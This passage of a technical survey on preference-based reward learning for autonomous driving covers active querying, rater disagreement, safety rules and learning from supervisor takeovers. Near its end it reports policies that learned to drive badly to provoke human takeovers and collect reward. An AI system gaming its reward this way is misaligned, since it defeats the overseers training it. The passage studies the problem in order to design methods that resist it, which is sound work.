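where H is entropy, measured in bits. For the question above, the gain is 0.95 − 0.47 = 0.48 bits. For two identical clips it is 1 − 1 = 0. In tests with 100 randomly drawn rewards and simulated answers, Bıyık and colleagues found that information gain learned faster than volume removal. This was true even with an "about equal" option, which stops volume removal from favouring identical clips. Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, because it avoids pairs that would leave the person guessing.

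In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024), ten people each answered 150 questions about driving in the simulator. Working out the best question takes time, so the program prepared ten at once and had to keep them from being too similar. The researchers watched the car in one scenario and judged that, after about 70 answers, the learned rewards produced safe and sensible driving that differed somewhat from person to person. Designers had already reduced driving to a few features, and a network that had to find the features itself would need many more labels.

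*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) uses a threshold to control how readily a car on a crowded simulated highway asks for help. Designers can adjust it to accept a lower score in exchange for fewer questions. A trained network with access to the true preferences answered the questions, so the study doesn't show how many a person would tolerate.

### Reusing unlabelled driving

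Early in training there may be nothing worth asking about. An untrained policy mostly jerks the wheel at random, and two clips of this give a person little to compare. PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced in 2021, therefore starts with a phase that uses no labels. The policy earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states,

r = log(distance from this state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states visited),

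so it learns to produce varied behaviour before anyone has to judge it.

PEBBLE's other technique is relabelling. The learner stores every step it has taken, along with the reward that the reward model predicted at the time. Each new batch of comparisons changes the reward model, so PEBBLE recalculates all the stored rewards and lets the policy learn from the old steps again. One new label can therefore change the reward for hundreds of thousands of past steps without more driving or human time.

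Relabelling would suit a driving team with a large archive of recordings. The exploration phase is harder to transfer to driving, because a car that seeks unfamiliar states will soon leave the road. Exploration belongs in a simulator, and a team that already has a cloned policy may not need this phase.

SURF, by Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), creates extra labels from existing ones in two ways. When the reward model predicts with very high confidence which of two unlabelled clips a person would prefer, SURF adds that prediction to the training data as a pseudo-label. It also crops labelled clips at random and keeps the original label, so one comparison of two 50-step clips becomes many comparisons of slightly shorter ones. The original labels came from a scripted teacher, a program that uses the true reward to choose between clips.

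Both shortcuts could go wrong in driving. If a reward model makes high-confidence errors about tight gaps, its pseudo-labels will reinforce them. Cropping assumes that every part of the better clip is better, but if a car drives well for five seconds and then hits a kerb, removing the last half-second removes the reason for the label.

### Keeping up with the policy

A label can improve the reward model without improving the policy. If the car has stopped driving onto the verge, comparing two more clips of it doing so will make the reward model more accurate only in situations the policy no longer reaches. Hu, Li and colleagues called this query-policy misalignment in 2023. Their method, QPA, selects clips for labelling from the policy's most recent experience and trains the policy more often on that experience.

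*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu et al., 2025) compared QPA, PEBBLE and several other methods on six simulated robot tasks, such as opening a door or a window. A scripted teacher supplied 250 labels for four tasks and 1,000 for the other two. PEBBLE and QPA had the same average final success rate, 53%. QPA did much better at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) but much worse at closing a window (26% against 60%), so matching questions to the policy didn't reliably help.

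SENIOR chooses pairs of clips for people to compare by drawing random pairs and keeping the 30% with the most movement, measured by how spread out the robot's hand positions are. From these, it picks the pairs whose two clips move in the most different directions. It also guides exploration by giving the policy a bonus, which is large in states that are common in the preference data but that the policy has rarely visited. The bonus shrinks as training goes on.

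Adding both components raised PEBBLE's average success rate from 53% to 86%, and that of another method, MRN, from 54% to 97%. On the door-lock task, the MRN version came close to 100% success with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Success fell sharply on the two tasks where the team made 10% of the labels wrong, so the gains depended on accurate labels.

Ni and colleagues say that people find such pairs easier to compare. Their experiments can't confirm this, because the comparisons were made by a program that adds up rewards, for which every pair is equally easy. The rule would also need to change for driving. In a left turn, the hardest decision is often to keep waiting, and a clip of a stationary car has the least movement. Two cars that make the same turn follow nearly the same path, so the direction of movement won't distinguish a turn through a safe gap from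 one through a tight gap.

### Asking why

A comparison takes several seconds to watch and yields at most one bit of information. Asking the person for a reason as well yields more information from the same viewing. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tried this in a car-racing game, with a person giving the answers.

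A network trained on 600 recorded drives to predict what the game would show next served as a learned simulator. A person then drove in it for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose, to create clips. For each pair of clips, the person said whether each was safe, and chose the better one only if both were.

The answers set the label μ in the Bradley–Terry loss. μ is 1 if only the first clip is safe, and 0.75 if both are safe and the person prefers the first. With μ = 0.75, the loss is lowest when the model gives the first clip a 75% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a difference in return of ln 3, or about 1.1 points. With μ = 1, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. Training therefore lowers the returns of unsafe clips much more than those of merely slow ones.

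The person took about 66 minutes to answer 500 questions with reasons and 62 minutes without, so giving reasons added little time. The resulting car slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass, but it covered less of the track and so earned a significantly lower return. This trade-off suits city driving but not racing.

Labeling mistakes did serious harm only when a pair included an unsafe clip. When the researchers changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car still stayed on the road and lost only a little return. When they changed about 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, its driving collapsed. A small budget for checking labels should therefore go to pairs with an unsafe clip.

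Harder scenes needed more labels, 1,000 when the track had potholes and 1,500 when it also had other cars. Reasons also let the team rank hazards, but when it gave cars less weight than grass and potholes, the policy hit more cars, and the collisions pushed it into more potholes.

### Labels from a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can replace the human labeler altogether. An early version, RL-VLM-F (Wang et al., 2024), gave the model two images and a written goal and asked which image was closer to the goal. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) replaced single images with video, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare clips of robot tasks.

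| Material shown to the model | Correct | Wrong | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of images | 41.6% | 15.6% | 42.8% |
| Pairs of videos | 51.5% | 15.0% | 33.5% |

CoRe discards pairs without a preference when it trains the reward network. Of the remaining labels, 77% were correct with video and 73% with images, so video mainly helped the model decide more often. The 23% error rate with video is more than twice the 10% that badly hurt SENIOR.

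CoRe reached an average success rate of 99.0% on seven tasks with 500 labels each, compared with 56.8% for RL-VLM-F with 5,000 labels and 99.3% for a detailed hand-written reward. Half of CoRe's reward is code written by a language model, and the labels help choose between versions of that code. The other half is learned directly from the labels, and its average success rate was only 59% when used by itself.

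A full run cost an average of $0.37 in fees and took 2.15 hours, without anyone watching clips. In the car-racing study, 500 comparisons took one person about an hour, so the saving on a single task is modest. The saving would matter more to a team that retrains its policy every week and needs new labels each time.

The labels also reflect a different judgement from a human rater's. In *CoRe*, "correct" means that the model chose the clip in which the robot had completed more of the task, and no person rated the clips. The choices reflect the model's training and the researchers' prompt. Newer models will probably judge completion more accurately, but two left turns that both reach the far side are equally complete, even if one frightened the passengers. Among the driving studies, the closest comparison with human judgement comes from Gran Turismo, where a video model agreed with human judges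 nearly as often as they agreed with each other, but less often when it was given only the video.

### Programs that stand in for people

Most of the results above come from simulated teachers, which are programs that can answer a million questions overnight and treat every method the same way. With human teachers, testing seven methods on six tasks with five runs each, as in SENIOR, would have required about 105,000 answers.

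The usual scripted teacher adds up the true reward in each clip and always picks the higher total. *B-Pref*, the benchmark by Lee, Smith and colleagues, makes this teacher less perfect. Its general form gives the probability of choosing the first clip as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂))), with R = Σ γ^(H−t) rₜ,

where H is the number of steps in a clip, β sets how consistent the teacher is and γ how short-sighted.

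- The erring teacher works out the right answer, then gives the opposite one 10% of the time.
- The short-sighted teacher has γ below 1, so the end of a clip counts most. With γ = 0.9, the first step of a 26-step left turn counts for about 7% as much as the last. The teacher would almost ignore the choice of gap and judge the exit.
- The undecided teacher calls two clips equal if their totals are close. A related version skips a pair if neither clip is good enough to be worth judging.

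Simulating these faults tests whether a method can recover a known reward from imperfect answers. But each faulty teacher still bases its answers on that reward, and researchers score the policy with the same reward. If the reward leaves out something people care about, such as how late the car brakes, neither the teacher's answers nor the score will reveal the omission.

### When people answered instead

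Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of teacher directly. They recruited about 100 people with no background in robotics, who made 2,000 comparisons of five-second clips of simulated driving for each of three tasks. A reward model trained on these comparisons then scored 1,000 recorded drives, and a policy learned from those recordings without driving during training.

| Task | Hand-written reward used directly | Scripted teacher with that reward | Crowd |
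|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising on a three-lane road | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Coping with cars that cut in | 85% | 81% | 80% |
| Left turn at an intersection | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Average success | 70% | 63% | 71% |

The first two columns of results use the same reward, so the drop from 70% to 63% comes from learning it from comparisons. Training on crowd labels raised the result above 70%, mostly because of gains on the left turn. In one example at the intersection, the policy trained on crowd labels waited behind a stopped car, while the one trained on the hand-written reward drove into it.

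The labellers' instructions, however, ranked reaching the finish first, then avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and then speed. The team discarded work that didn't match expert answers closely enough. With worked examples and this filter, labellers agreed with the experts on 98% of a test set for the left turn. The study therefore shows that ordinary people can apply a rule reliably, but it gives little evidence of what they want from a car.

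The rule in the crowd workers' instructions may itself explain the better left turns. The hand-written reward gives one point per metre and subtracts 40 for a collision, so a car that covers 50 metres in five seconds and then crashes gains 10 points from these two terms, while one that waits gains none. A scripted teacher would therefore tend to prefer the crash, though a crowd worker following the instructions would prefer the wait. A program could have applied the same instructions at no cost. On nine tasks with simulated walking, hopping and running robots, where the rewards are simpler, crowd and scripted labels gave almost the same average score (73.3 and 73.7) with the most consistent algorithm and a standard reward network.

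Answers diverged much more from the hand-written reward when a person judged freely. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained a drone to fly continuous vertical loops. One person viewed 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips and gave 1,000 usable labels. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Excluding ties, the person agreed with the hand-written reward on only 60.7% of pairs, despite having designed it.

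A scripted teacher using this reward would have contradicted its designer on 39% of those pairs, nearly four times the error rate of *B-Pref*'s erring teacher. Merk and colleagues attribute the gap to qualities the reward doesn't capture, such as smoothness and timing. They also note that viewers can see the shape of the drone's path but not how much energy the drone uses. Some of the gap may also come from inconsistent answers, but they don't report how often the person would have given the same answer twice.

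Their method makes allowance for uncertain rewards. Five networks predict the reward for each step, and their disagreement gives each clip's return a spread σ as well as a mean m. The predicted chance that the first clip wins is

P = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means of 3 and 2 and a spread of 1 for each, P is 76%. With a spread of 0.1, it is almost 100%. The same disagreement helps choose the next pairs and adds a bonus that draws the policy towards behaviour the networks can't yet score.

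With 1,000 labels from a scripted teacher, policies trained by this method earned 88% as much reward as those trained directly on the hand-written reward, compared with 55% for a standard preference method. These are averages over three runs that varied widely. The policy trained on the person's 1,000 labels flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. The team then used human comparisons to teach the drone a vertical figure of eight, for which nobody had written a reward. The person who labelled the loops also chose which version of that policy to fly, and no independent viewers compared the flights, so it is untested whether other people would prefer the loops to those of a policy trained on the hand-written reward.

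## When people disagree about good driving

The drone's loops reflected one person's judgement. When several people label the same drives, some of their answers will conflict, and the right response depends on why they conflict. Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a narrow street. The car behind it can cross into the oncoming lane to pass, or wait. A hundred people watch a clip of each plan, and they split evenly over which they prefer.

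### Four causes of a split

Some raters may have made mistakes, such as pressing the wrong key or looking away. The pair may also be unclear. If the video doesn't show whether the oncoming lane is free, a rater who has to choose will guess. Raters may also agree on the facts but have different tastes in rides. Or they may have different interests. A passenger who is late gains from passing, a cyclist coming the other way bears some of the risk, and a regulator has to consider what happens if every car does the same.

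Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out how much a set of labels can reveal about disagreement between raters. If the labels are anonymous and raters must pick one clip, even a million labels show only the average preference. To learn more, a team can ask some raters the same question twice and add a "can't say" button.

| Cause of an even split | Two different raters disagree | A rater contradicts their own earlier answer | Raters press "can't say" when they can |
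|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps with fixed views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Real splits will be mixtures. The lasting part is

τ = 2 × (D_different − D_same),

where D_different is how often two raters disagree and D_same is how often a rater contradicts themselves. If these are 50% and 20%, τ is 0.6, out of a maximum of 1 for an even split. The formula treats a rater's two answers as independent, so the repeat should come late enough for the rater to have forgotten the first.

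Under Saravanan and colleagues' rule, a system asks again or abstains if many raters can't say which clip is better. Otherwise, it personalizes when τ is high and averages out the noise when τ is low. In their simulations, a program needed both the repeats and the button to choose reliably among these responses, and it also had 512 anonymous labels for each question. Few driving teams could collect that many for one pair of clips, so the check is probably practical only for a few important scenes.

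Asking people to repeat their ratings doesn't separate tastes from interests, because both produce stable answers. Changing the rater's role might separate them. If someone wants the car to pass a cyclist when they watch from the passenger seat, but to wait when they watch from the bicycle, their answer depends on their role rather than on who they are. Such conflicts are easy to find. In *Willingness to take responsibility*, people disagreed about whether a self-driving car should put its driver or pedestrians first.

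Repeated comparisons may also fail to show how strongly people prefer one option to another. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two populations that give the same pattern of answers to a fixed number of repeated comparisons, even though the same option is better on average for one population and worse for the other.

### What a single reward model does with the split

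When the labels are split evenly between two plans, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest if the plans have equal returns. The reward model therefore learns to score them equally, even though all hundred raters may prefer one plan or the other.

Equal returns do no harm if the policy picks one plan and sticks to it, but averaging the plans can be dangerous. Suppose passing means moving 3 metres to the left at 20 km/h, and waiting means staying in lane at 0 km/h. A policy that copies both plans by minimizing squared error will move 1.5 metres to the left at 10 km/h, and may stop half out of its lane behind the van. A planner that chooses again several times a second can end up in the same place by starting to pass and then switching to waiting. The reward model may not penalize this halfway plan, since a network that gives two plans the same score may give a similar score to anything in between.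 The easiest remedy is to show raters the halfway plan as well, which both camps would presumably rank last.

Uneven splits cause a different problem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Suppose the raters compare three plans: passing, waiting close behind the van and waiting further back. Sixty percent rank them in that order. The other 40% prefer waiting close, then waiting further back, then passing.

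- Passing beats each of the other plans 60% of the time, so it averages 60%.
- Waiting close beats passing 40% of the time and waiting further back 100% of the time, so it averages 70%.
- Waiting further back averages 20%.

The reward model therefore favours waiting close, even though most raters would rather pass. It would favour passing if the third plan were left out, so the choice of clips can decide the outcome. Raters can also change the outcome by answering strategically. If the 60% who prefer passing pretend to prefer waiting further back to waiting close, waiting close drops to 40% and passing wins. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can fit any scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real reward learning uses few comparisons and a restricted model, which makes its voting rule harder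 to identify.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a distribution of scores for each option instead of one number. A wide spread is a sign that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was, affects the answers, and a cautious policy can avoid options that might score very badly. They tested this on chatbots, where each answer can be judged on its own. Driving is a sequence of decisions, and *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) argues that sequential tasks need a complete, coherent reward or policy for each group. The people who want to pass the van also want the car to pull out early and accelerate, while those who want to wait want it to hang back. Separate score distributions for each step don't show which choices the same people want.

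### When pooling labels helps

Pooling works well when raters want the same thing and make independent mistakes. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among seven raters is right 87% of the time, and among fifteen, 95%. In the van example, adding raters only brings the split closer to 50:50, and the majority label depends on who happened to take part.

A vote can also give more weight to more reliable raters. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) base each rater's weight on how that rater's answers vary together with everyone else's, so they don't need to know the correct answers. They simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters, most of whom were wrong on 15 to 40% of pairs. Training a simulated robot on the weighted vote usually worked better than using a simple majority, especially when some raters were much worse than others.

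The team can also use the weights to find a minority that consistently wants something else, but only if it records who gave each label. Chhan and colleagues assume that most raters share a goal. If raters are evenly split, the method has no basis for deciding which group is wrong.

### Training a planner for one style

If the disagreement persists, a team can train a planner for one style at a time, much as the Gran Turismo researchers trained aggressive and timid racers. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this for road driving with TrajHF, described in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. TrajHF uses a diffusion model, which takes ten steps to turn random noise into a planned path for the next four seconds. After training the model on ordinary driving, the team fine-tuned it on clips of human driving that labellers had marked as aggressive,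 such as overtaking in the oncoming lane.

The fine-tuning used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. For each scene, the model samples eight paths. A path gets a higher reward the closer it is to the aggressive human's path, with the average distance and the final distance weighted equally. GRPO then calculates how many standard deviations each reward is above or below the average of the eight, as RAD-2 does for whole drives. Suppose two paths pass the van and get a reward of −0.5 each, while six wait and get −2.5 each. The mean is −2 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so passing scores +1.73 and waiting scores −0.58. Training therefore shifts the model towards passing. GRPO compares rewards with the group average, so it doesn't need a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward to expect.

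Fine-tuning on a few thousand clips could make the model forget how to drive normally. Li and colleagues therefore add an imitation term:

loss = L_RL + α · L_BC.

A copy of the original model generates paths, and L_BC rises if the new model assigns those paths low probability. A large α keeps the planner close to the original model. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.001 reduced the average distance from the aggressive human's path from 1.18 to 1.12 metres, and reduced a measure of the variety of planned paths from 0.36 to 0.26. Removing the term brought no further gain.

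Five professional labellers then compared the planners on 199 scenes in which the original planner had missed the intended aggressive style. They judged that the GRPO version matched the style at least as well as the original in 75% of cases, and that a version fine-tuned by plain imitation did so in 65%. These figures count ties as successes, so a planner identical to the original would have scored 100%.

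TrajHF handles the disagreement over the van by choosing one preference in advance, so a passenger who prefers to wait needs another planner. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one policy for everybody. Thirty people drove through 20 scenarios in CARLA and filled in a questionnaire about their habits. A network learned to turn each questionnaire into a list of numbers that matched the person's recorded driving, and the policy receives this list as an input. Ten evaluators watched drives made for four of the people and rated their similarity to the person's own driving between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10. Two of the four had played no part in personalizing the policy.

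Passengers can also give instructions such as "I'm late for work". These change the reward weights, the preferred speed and the minimum time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit something if nothing changed course or speed. Asking the car to hurry therefore also reduces its safety margin. The policy completed 67.4% of routes with aggressive instructions and 71.6% with conservative ones. For one driver's profile, switching to aggressive instructions lowered the driving score in emergency-braking scenes from 95 to 84.

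### Passengers may not want their own style

*Drive My Way* takes a person's own driving as the target. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether people want a car that drives like them. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. On a later day, they experienced four versions of several manoeuvres: their own driving, another participant's, an aggressive style and a defensive one. The team had changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that participants would not recognize their own driving.

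Overall, the participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, though they thought they were choosing their own. On each task, 80 to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to how they drove, but 46 to 67% failed to identify their actual style. The correlation was 0.86 between preferred and perceived style, but only 0.40 between perceived and actual style.

A person's demonstration is therefore a poor guide to what they want as a passenger. Asking "do you want the car to drive like you?" is no better, because people will say yes but have a different driving style in mind. The study was small, its participants were young, and the simulator didn't move, so they couldn't feel the braking. They also chose from only four styles, so their favorite may not have been what they wanted.

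In *Driving Like Yourself* (2026), 50 participants preferred a personalized model to a baseline 76% of the time on one route and 72% on another. This doesn't settle the matter, because the baseline wasn't a more cautious version of each person's own style, which is the option Basu and colleagues' results support.

One person's preferences can also vary. Basu and colleagues found that the gap between how people drive and how they want the car to drive depended on the task. *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajednia, Akash and colleagues) reports that the preferred style depends on the scenario and on how much the person trusts the car. A label from someone's first nervous ride may therefore be out of date a month later. The passenger's personality may matter too. The University of Michigan's *What humans want in an automated vehicle*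 reports that riders felt least safe when they scored high on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability and the car scored lower.

Comfort may be easier to measure than style. *Improving Intelligent Vehicle Control with a Prediction Model of Passenger Comfort* describes an experiment in which a trained driver imitated an automated car for 60 participants, and predicts their comfort from how unstable their posture became. Such measurements could help explain why people disagree about a manoeuvre. If those who object to a pass sway more during it than those who approve, they may be objecting to the acceleration rather than to the decision to pass.

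### Leaving the weights open

If a person's preference changes from trip to trip, the car can let them adjust its driving style. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces style to a single number that the user sets. The system uses written rules to compare drives, which saves human labour, and learns the scale from these comparisons. But a single number can't describe the preferences of a passenger who wants both fast motorway driving and wide gaps around cyclists, so the policy would need several objectives.

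Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a reward model that gives each step one score per objective. Every label comes with weights w that add up to 1. The Bradley–Terry model compares the weighted returns w · R₁ and w · R₂, where R₁ and R₂ list each clip's discounted return on every objective. The policy takes w as an input, so changing the weights changes the driving without retraining.

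Scoring progress and clearance separately can make conflicting preferences consistent. Suppose passing a van scores 1 for progress and 0.2 for clearance, while waiting scores 0 and 1. Someone who puts a weight of 0.6 on progress and 0.4 on clearance values passing at 0.68 and waiting at 0.4. Someone with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 values passing at 0.44 and waiting at 0.7. They prefer different actions because their weights differ, even though they agree on the scores. The two actions are equally good when the weight on progress is about 0.44, so a policy that is given the passenger's weight can pass above that value and wait below it, rather than stop halfway.

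In a simulated highway test, the objectives were speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions. The policy performed better, on average across many sets of weights, than one trained directly on the true rewards. But the labels came from a scripted teacher, which compared each sampled pair under ten sets of weights. A person would find it hard to say which clip is better if speed counts for 60% and lane position for 10%. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) avoid this question by learning from people's behaviour what each value means in a given setting and how much weight each person gives it. They tested this on simulated firefighting and route choice, not on driving manoeuvres.

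The highway test also shows a risk of making safety an adjustable objective. A step at top speed adds 1 point and a crash subtracts 1 point, so with equal weights, a single fast step offsets a crash. A passenger could also set the collision weight to zero, which removes the penalty.

### Rules that taste can't override

Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, keep safety out of this trade. An expert first writes the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "always stay at least 1.5 metres from the cyclist" and "reach the junction within 20 seconds". Every drive gets a margin for each rule, which is positive if the drive obeys the rule and negative if it doesn't. When a drive must obey both rules, its score is

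r = min(w₁ · m₁, w₂ · m₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the margins and w₁ and w₂ are learned weights. The weights must be positive, so they can change the size of a score but never its sign.

| Drive | Clearance margin | Time margin | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 4 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cautious | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Too close | −0.1 | 8 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

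In this example, preferences determine whether the brisk drive or the cautious one scores higher. The drive that comes too close to the cyclist scores below both under any positive weights, even if every rater prefers it.

The best weights are hard to find because they multiply the margins inside nested minimums and maximums. Karagulle and colleagues first remove the parts of the formula that can't affect a drive's score. They then take logarithms, which turns the products into sums that a standard solver can handle. The solver searches for the weights that rank the most pairs as people did. In a simulated navigation task with five comparisons, reversing one answer changed the robot's route.

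To test the method on real data, the researchers used Formula 1 results, treating each car as preferred to those that finished behind it. Their formula covered laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car in front, lap times and pit stops. They learned the weights from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races at Monza and predicted the order of the 2025 race. Among cars that finished, the method ordered 92.9% of pairs correctly in the training races and 81.7% in 2025, about the same as the best of 10,000 random sets of weights (82.5%). With retired cars and non-starters included, it reached 85.3% in 2025, compared with an average of 78.8% for random search. Leaving lap times out of the formula reduced that 85.3% to 64.7%, so the expert's choice of rules mattered a good deal. The test involved neither passengers' tastes nor road safety, so the support for using the method in cars comes from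 the proof about signs.

Even in theory, the guarantee covers only the rules the expert wrote, and it depends on the car measuring its margins correctly. In an emergency, every available plan may break a rule. All the scores are then negative, and the learned weights determine which plan scores best.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Karagulle and colleagues want to keep safety separate from preferences because users can't always judge what is safe. A car that passes a cyclist with 30 centimetres to spare looks fine in a clip where nothing goes wrong. Consent is also a problem, because the passenger chooses the driving style and saves the time, while the cyclist bears part of the risk and has no say. By this argument, passengers may choose how briskly the car accelerates on an empty road, but not how close it comes to other people.

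Rules also depend on judgement. A minimum clearance of 1.5 metres still leaves some risk. Two metres would be safer, but the car would get stuck behind more vans and cyclists. Logic can enforce either number, but a person has to choose it by deciding how much delay the extra safety is worth. The designer of a hand-written reward makes a similar choice, often without noticing, about how many crashes to accept in exchange for completing trips.

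The reply is right about where the number comes from, but that doesn't mean each passenger should choose it. Letting passengers choose works if raters disagree about the van because of taste, since each can have the ride they want. But if they disagree because one of them is on the bicycle, a passenger setting lets the passenger decide for both. With a written limit, cyclists and regulators can at least see the judgement and argue about it.

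Even with a minimum passing distance, driving preferences affect safety. If the minimum is 1.5 metres, a car set to "brisk" may pass every cyclist at exactly that distance, while one set to "cautious" leaves 2.5 metres. A regulator should therefore choose a minimum that would be acceptable even if every car passed at that distance.

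## Learning from a supervisor who takes the wheel

A supervisor at the controls can stop a car that is still learning before it hits a cyclist, which written limits and ratings of finished clips can't do. Each takeover also produces training data. Kendall and colleagues used takeovers only to end a drive, while later methods also learn from what the supervisor did next.

Suppose a car is waiting to turn left when its driving policy starts to accelerate into a tight gap, and the supervisor brakes. The takeover shows that the supervisor preferred braking to accelerating. It is much like a preference label, except that the supervisor has to judge the acceleration before seeing where it leads.

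A supervisor's inaction is harder to interpret than a takeover, just as silence is hard to interpret when people score driving live. Its meaning depends partly on the supervisor's instructions. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) had drivers take over when the car seemed unsafe, so doing nothing showed only that they considered it safe. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) also encouraged takeovers when the car broke traffic rules or did something the supervisor wouldn't have done, so doing nothing came closer to approval. Even a takeover doesn't prove that the policy made a mistake, because drivers sometimes take over when its plan was reasonable, as Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving While Deployed*.

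### Keeping only the human's actions

A DAgger expert often has to give the right action without fully controlling the car. In one version, the car carries out either the expert's action or the policy's at each step, chosen by a weighted coin toss, so a human driver's steering takes effect only some of the time. Kelly and colleagues argue that this feels like a lag in the controls, which changes how people drive and makes their recorded actions worse training examples.

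HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets a human supervisor decide when to take control from the policy and when to return it. The policy is first trained to imitate human driving, then drives until the supervisor takes over. The supervisor has sole control until the car is safe again and they hand it back. The program adds only the supervisor's actions to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats the process.

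Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres, in a randomly chosen lane. They first trained the policy on 10,000 human actions, then added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose results became unstable in later rounds, when the policy drove more of the time.

The team then used a real car with simulated obstacles. One person supervised the policy with an extra steering wheel and pedals, while a safety driver monitored the car. In tests of equal length, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit one simulated car. The DAgger policy left the road once and hit one simulated car, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little driving to give statistically meaningful results.

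HG-DAgger discards the actions the supervisor overruled and all the driving in which the supervisor did not intervene. The policy therefore learns how to recover, but not which of its own actions made recovery necessary.

### Using the overruled action too

Peng and colleagues' Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) uses both kinds of discarded data. It adapts Q-learning so the network can estimate the value Q(s, a) of each action without a reward.

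1. While the policy drives, the program stores each state, action and next state in one buffer.
2. During a takeover, it stores both the human's action a_h and the action a_n that the policy would have taken in a second buffer. The car carries out only the human's.
3. Training moves the value of the human's action towards +1 and that of the overruled action towards −1, by minimizing (Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)².
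4. For steps from both buffers, training also moves Q(s, a) towards γ max Q(s′, a′), the discounted value of the best next action. This is temporal-difference learning, the usual Q-learning update, with the reward left out.
5. The policy learns to choose the actions with the highest values.

Step 4 spreads the labels to unlabelled driving. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action one step before a state where the human's action has a value of 1 gets a value of 0.99. The value is about 0.90 ten steps before that state and about 0.37 a hundred steps before it.

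Takeovers become rarer as the policy improves, so random sampling would draw fewer human actions. Peng and colleagues saw policies forget how to pull away from a standstill, even after several demonstrations, because pulling away takes up only a small part of each drive. PVP therefore draws half of every training batch from each buffer.

An earlier method by several of the same researchers, HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), also raises the values of human actions and lowers those of overruled ones. It minimizes Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h), which can keep falling forever as the two values move apart. Expanding PVP's squared loss gives

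Q(s, a_h)² + Q(s, a_n)² + 2[Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)] + 2,

which contains the same difference, but the squared terms stop the values from growing without limit. This matters most when people use a gamepad, because they tend to push the stick all the way. According to Peng and colleagues, unbounded values then teach the policy to make equally extreme movements.

### Why a reward for human control backfires

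It would be simpler to give the learner a reward of +1 for each human action and −1 for each overruled one, then run ordinary reinforcement learning. The −1 causes a problem because the usual update needs the state that an action leads to, and the car never carries out the overruled action. Observing that state would mean letting the car do something the supervisor considered dangerous.

The only remaining reward is the +1 for each step under human control. In a preliminary experiment, policies trained this way learned nothing useful, however much help they got. They learned to drive badly because that makes the human take over, which earns points. With a discount factor of 0.99, a takeover of 100 steps is worth about 63 points, while driving well without help earns nothing.

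PVP greatly weakens this incentive. The action that provokes a takeover gets a value of −1, and the +1 is a target for the value itself, so it doesn't add up over a long takeover. But the incentive may not disappear entirely, because Step 4 gives a high value to states just before a human demonstration, even if the human took over because the policy had driven badly.

HACO deals with this by charging the policy for takeovers. Huang and colleagues use the same charge in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, where it applies only to the first step of a takeover:

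cost = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (|a_n| |a_h|).

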